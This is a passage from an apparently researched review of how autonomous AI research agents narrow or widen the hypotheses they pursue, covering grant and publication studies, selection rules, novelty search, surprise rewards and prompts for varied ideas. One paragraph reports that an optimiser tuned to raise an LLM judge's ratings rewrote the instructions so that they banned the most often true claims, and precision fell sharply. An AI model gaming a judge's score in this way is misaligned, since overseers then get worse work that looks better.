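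Nobody assigned the subjects at random, so other explanations are possible. For example, popular areas of economics may have better public data, which would help any author. But if designers use such rankings to decide which papers or agents to develop further, they will tend to drop work on unfamiliar subjects, whether the agents write it badly or the judge undervalues it.

### Grants and papers by people who use AI

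Much larger studies have looked at scientists who use AI as a tool. A person still chooses the project in these studies, so they provide only indirect evidence about autonomous agents.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), using all publicly released awards from 2021 to 2025 and confidential applications from two large universities. To estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written or edited, they compared its words with those of abstracts from 2021 and of versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They measured how distinctive a project was by its average cosine distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year.

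Abstracts with more signs of AI use were less distinctive. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of estimated AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. The pattern held when Qian and colleagues compared only grants from the same investigator, so it can't be explained only by cautious scientists using AI more.

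At the NIH, greater AI use was also associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more publications per grant, though not with significantly more highly cited ones. At the NSF, it was associated with neither advantage. Applicants to the NIH may therefore have a reason to keep using AI even if it makes their proposals more ordinary. In the game between authors and reviewers that Liu and colleagues describe, safe work spreads because it is rewarded in this way.

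These are correlations, and comparing proposals from the same investigator doesn't rule out every other explanation. A scientist might write an ambitious proposal by hand and use a model to finish a routine one quickly. Distinctiveness is also measured from the text of the abstract, so if a model rewrites an unusual proposal in standard phrases, the abstract may resemble earlier grants more closely even though the planned research is the same. Researchers could isolate the effect of rewording by having a model edit existing abstracts and measuring how much their distinctiveness changes.

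Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar narrowing across the natural sciences in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics and had 22% less engagement between scientists.

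Most of the AI tools in that study were not language models. The papers go back to 1980, and for most of that time scientists used AI to classify images or make predictions from data. A consensus prior learned from scientific text can't explain a narrowing that involves such tools. Hao and colleagues point to the availability of data, since AI is most useful where data is plentiful and scientists who adopt AI move towards those areas. The study is also observational, so the scientists who adopted AI may already have preferred such topics.

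Research agents depend on data at least as much as these scientists did. The agents in Zurich, for instance, can study only questions they can answer with public datasets. An agent might therefore never test a hypothesis about a subject with little data, even if its model assigns the hypothesis a fairly high probability.

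## Design changes meant to keep unusual hypotheses in play

Designers can change how an agent selects, searches for or proposes hypotheses so that it drops fewer unusual ones early. Researchers have tested changes to selection and search mostly against results that a program can check, and changes to how agents propose hypotheses almost entirely with diversity scores or other models' ratings.

### Selecting claims that other models doubt

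An agent can draft more ideas than it needs and then choose among them by some rule other than plausibility. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tried this on a public table of accuracies for every network in a family of small image-recognition networks. Language models proposed claims about how the networks' parts interact, for example that swapping one part helps more when another is missing. A program checked each claim against the table. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 were true.

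A panel of other models had rated every claim without seeing the table, and Yang and Shi adjusted these ratings to match how often such claims were true. They then scored each run by adding up

*T* − *π*

over its claims, where *T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and *π* is the panel's adjusted probability. A true claim that the panel rated at 30% adds 0.7, while one rated at 90% adds only 0.1. A false claim rated at 30% subtracts 0.3.

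In the version that worked, Claude Sonnet drafted 30 claims and was then told, in a second request, to keep ten that it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%.

| Method | Average score per run |
|---|---|
| Ask for ten claims directly | 1.10 |
| Draft 30, keep the ten most likely to be true | 0.91 |
| Draft 30, keep ten at random | 1.32 |
| Draft 30, keep ten by the rule | 2.87 |

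The rule scored 1.77 higher than direct requests and raised precision (the share of claims that were true) from 79% to 83%, but it used more than three times as many tokens. Keeping the most likely claims did worse than choosing at random, which should concern anyone whose pipeline ranks ideas by plausibility. This is partly because the scoring gives little credit for claims that everyone expects, even when they are true.

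The step may not work as its wording suggests. When Yang and Shi separately asked Sonnet how likely the claims were, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. Only five of the 24 selection replies mentioned other models. The kept claims were more often ones that the panel doubted, but nobody knows how Sonnet picked them.

The gain also depends on a few claims that came up repeatedly. Allowing for this repetition widens the 90% interval from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30, and the gain is no longer distinguishable from zero if Sonnet's own ratings replace the panel's. About 0.73 of the 1.77 gain came from avoiding false claims, most of which narrowly missed the threshold for truth. Yang and Shi confirmed the gain for one model on one table. When they applied the rule to claims by a GPT model, it beat choosing the most likely claims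 on that table but not on a second one. The panel consisted of other language models, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule finds truths that scientists doubt.

Tuning a system to raise an LLM judge's ratings did much more harm. In the same study, an optimiser rewrote the instructions for proposing claims to improve a judge's ratings of novelty and quality. The ratings went up, but precision fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the model and the table. The new instructions banned the two kinds of claim that were most often true, on the grounds that they were obvious to experts. The number of true claims that the panel put below 50% also fell in four of the six combinations of model and table, so the loss of precision was usually not offset by finding more unconventional truths. This was a single optimisation run, and other judges or instructions might do less damage.

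### Searching for novelty and keeping several kinds of solution

Some search methods protect ideas that score badly at first. Novelty search, an extreme case, ignores the score altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested it in *Abandoning Objectives* by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Ordinary selection favoured robots that finished near the goal, so it kept breeding robots that got stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search favoured robots that finished far from where earlier ones had, and it solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for ordinary selection and four for random selection.

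When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only five of 100 runs, and ordinary selection in two. Novelty search failed because a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. An agent rewarded only for novel hypotheses would face the same problem, since it could keep producing strange claims without learning anything.

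Newer systems usually still score candidates but compare each one only with similar ones. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for searching documents, sorts them into a grid by length and by how much their code differs from the rest. A new program enters a cell if the cell is empty or if the program scores higher than the one already there. A mediocre program can therefore survive as the best in its cell and later lead to a better one. The archive in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) also records failed programs, along with the agent's description of each, so a later attempt can return to an idea that failed because of a coding mistake.

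Many systems also divide their programs into populations, often called islands, that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members, so an early success on one island can't immediately displace everything on the others. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, draws on both methods. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers give few details of how it does so.

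Measured results for these methods are mixed. In an experiment on mathematical problems, *CodeEvolve* (2025) found that its agent needed a grid archive to surpass AlphaEvolve's results, and that keeping only the highest-scoring programs wasn't enough. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. One simple method asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best one. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs regardless of their scores, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

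These results may not conflict, because an archive helps a search that would otherwise keep returning to one leading program, and independent requests have no such program. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may also have affected the comparison. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), one long evolutionary run and ten short, separate runs, given the same total number of attempts, did about equally well on a difficult numerical task.

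How a problem is formulated may matter more than which search method is used. On one of the nine problems, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. An archive cannot preserve solutions that the formulation excludes. The grids also don't sort programs by whether their ideas contradict the literature, so an unconventional program may share a cell with a conventional one and be displaced by it.

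### Rewarding surprise

AutoDiscovery rewards an agent for results that change a model's mind. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, gave it datasets but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, asks a language model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, tests it on the data, and asks *n* more times with the results in the prompt. If the model answers yes *k*₁ times before the test and *k*₂ times after it, the system represents the model's belief by the distributions

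before: Beta(1 + *k*₁, 1 + *n* − *k*₁)

after: Beta(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂, 1 + 2*n* − *k*₁ − *k*₂).

A Beta distribution assigns a weight to every probability *θ* from 0 to 1. With *p* for the distribution before the test and *q* for the one after, the Bayesian surprise is

∫ *q*(*θ*) ln[*q*(*θ*)/*p*(*θ*)] d*θ*,

which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. The result counts as a surprise only if the average belief also crosses 0.5.

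Suppose two of the model's ten answers support an odd hypothesis before the test, and all ten support it afterwards. The model's average belief rises from 0.25 to 0.59, the Bayesian surprise is about 3.2, and the agent earns a reward. If the hypothesis fails the test and none of the later answers support it, the average falls to 0.14 and the reward is zero. The agent therefore earns nothing just for proposing an odd hypothesis. It can also earn a reward when a conventional hypothesis fails, and more of the surprises Agarwal and colleagues found were of this kind.

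A tree search with an exploration bonus uses these rewards to choose which hypotheses to build on. With 500 tests on each of 21 datasets, it found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods. People with graduate training in science or engineering agreed that 67% of its surprising results were surprising. When the system instead rewarded hypotheses that the model simply labeled surprising, the figure was only 11%.

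This formula is hardest to satisfy for the hypotheses that the model most firmly rejects. It pools the answers from before and after the test, so if all ten answers beforehand are no, all ten afterwards must be yes for the average to reach 0.5, and a hypothesis with only nine gets no credit. A follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, avoids this by comparing the average answer before the test with the average after it.

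The follow-up also deals with repeated surprises. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known difficulty in artificial curiosity called the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for every failed prediction could watch static forever, because it can never predict the next picture. One remedy is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting. AutoDiscovery's model never learned from its earlier discoveries, so the system could earn rewards for several forms of the same finding. Once the model could read the most similar earlier results, about 37.5% of the surprises disappeared.

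Changing only the reward to account for earlier results didn't help the search. The system found about 31% more new surprises after it also removed duplicates, favoured hypotheses unlike earlier ones, and filtered out any whose probability earlier results had already shifted by more than 0.2. That filter could drop unconventional hypotheses too early. If early evidence raised a hypothesis's probability from 10% to 40%, the filter would discard it just as it became worth testing. The follow-up acknowledges that the method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look.

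AutoDiscovery tests its hypotheses on real data, which is better evidence than a diversity score. But an agent that tries 500 hypotheses on one dataset will find some patterns by chance, and an improbable pattern is more likely than an expected one to be a fluke. Someone would need to retest the surprising results on new data to find out how many are true.

### Asking for more varied ideas

Prompts can make a model's ideas much more varied. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, identify two barriers to variety. The first is that separate sessions with a model tend to start with similar ideas, because they all draw on the same pooled knowledge, whereas people each know different things. The second is that early ideas within a session constrain later ones, an effect psychologists call fixation when it occurs in people.

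They tested remedies for both by comparing groups of 83 people or GPT-4o sessions, with each person or session proposing ten fitness products. To vary the starting points, they told each session to answer as a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. To reduce fixation, they had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then describe the products. They counted how many combinations of purpose, psychological need and product type the ideas covered.

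| Group | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| People | 196 |
| People who revised their titles | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 85 |
| GPT-4o with revised titles | 152 |
| GPT-4o with revised titles and ordinary personas | 240 |

Ordinary personas worked better than famous fitness entrepreneurs, perhaps because the entrepreneurs have too much in common. The personas also increased fixation, which is why combining the two remedies helped. Without them, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol started with an even narrower set of ideas than GPT-4o. Personas look more promising than mixing models, which added little variety in the experiment by Bisht and colleagues, but the studies used different tasks and measures. Deng and colleagues do not resolve how variety relates to novelty and feasibility, or whether the method works for scientific hypotheses.

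Another method, verbalized sampling, prompts a model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) prompts the model to sample from the full range of possible answers, while *Creative Priming* (2026) prompts it for unlikely ones. Prompting for unlikely answers seems better suited to finding unconventional hypotheses, but it lowered quality on some models. Compared with asking for answers directly, it reduced a judge's average score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4.

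Verbalized sampling may work because the model has its previous answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which doesn't require probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it did about as well as simply asking for all the answers in one list, and sometimes worse. None of these experiments checked whether unlikely answers were true or fruitful more often than the model's probabilities implied.

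A system that advises many scientists can also spread its suggestions out. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, built one called DivAlign and tried it on profiles of 95 AI researchers. It drafts several directions for each person, scores how well each direction fits that person's skills, and repeatedly picks the remaining direction with the highest value of

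fit − *λ* × similarity to the closest direction already chosen.

If *λ* is 0.2, a direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.62, while one with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.5 scores higher, at 0.66. When all 95 researchers were given their best-fitting direction, the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.663. DivAlign lowered this to 0.608 while keeping 99.9% of the fit.

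The apparent loss is therefore tiny, but a language model scored the fit and nobody carried out the research. Matching ideas to people's existing skills could also exclude newcomers like those who Azoulay and colleagues found had done influential work.

Adding agents to criticise wild ideas has weaker support. Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, had one model speculate freely while others searched for evidence against its ideas over eight rounds. This system generally did better than a single direct request, but one model revising its own ideas produced the highest rate of novel, well-formed hypotheses. The study used only two problems, and a model rated the feasibility of the hypotheses.

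Reducing variety made agents less successful in the experiment by Audran-Reiss and colleagues. The experiment didn't test personas or verbalized sampling, though, so it's unclear how much of the variety these methods add would be useful.

### Reserving budget for low-ranked ideas

A designer who doesn't trust an agent's ranking can reserve part of the budget for low-ranked ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that splits its choices similarly when selecting which program to develop next. By default, it takes the best program in the current population with 70% probability and explores with 30% probability. This shows that a reserve is easy to build, but not that 30% is the right share.

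Research funders provide little evidence on this. The Austrian lottery mentioned earlier protects borderline proposals but not those that experts rate poorly, and little seems to be known yet about how projects chosen by lottery turn out. The human checks at the "la Caixa" Foundation go further, but checking thousands of hypotheses in the same way would be hard.

A lottery would rarely save any particular idea. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ideas and 50 tests, and reserves five of the tests for ideas drawn at random from outside its top 45. Each of the 955 low-ranked ideas then has about a 0.5% chance of being tested. The agent gives up guaranteed tests of the ideas it ranked 46th to 50th, which is a small loss if its ranking is unreliable. One failed test may not be enough reason to drop an idea drawn this way, so the reserve may have to cover a second test.

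The lottery's main benefit would be information about the ideas the agent normally drops. After 20 such rounds, the agent would have tested 100 low-ranked ideas chosen at random. If each test detects 60% of true hypotheses and all 100 fail, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the low-ranked ideas are true. The agent could still be dropping more than 40 true ideas in every round, so the designer would need many more random tests to show that it rarely drops good ones.
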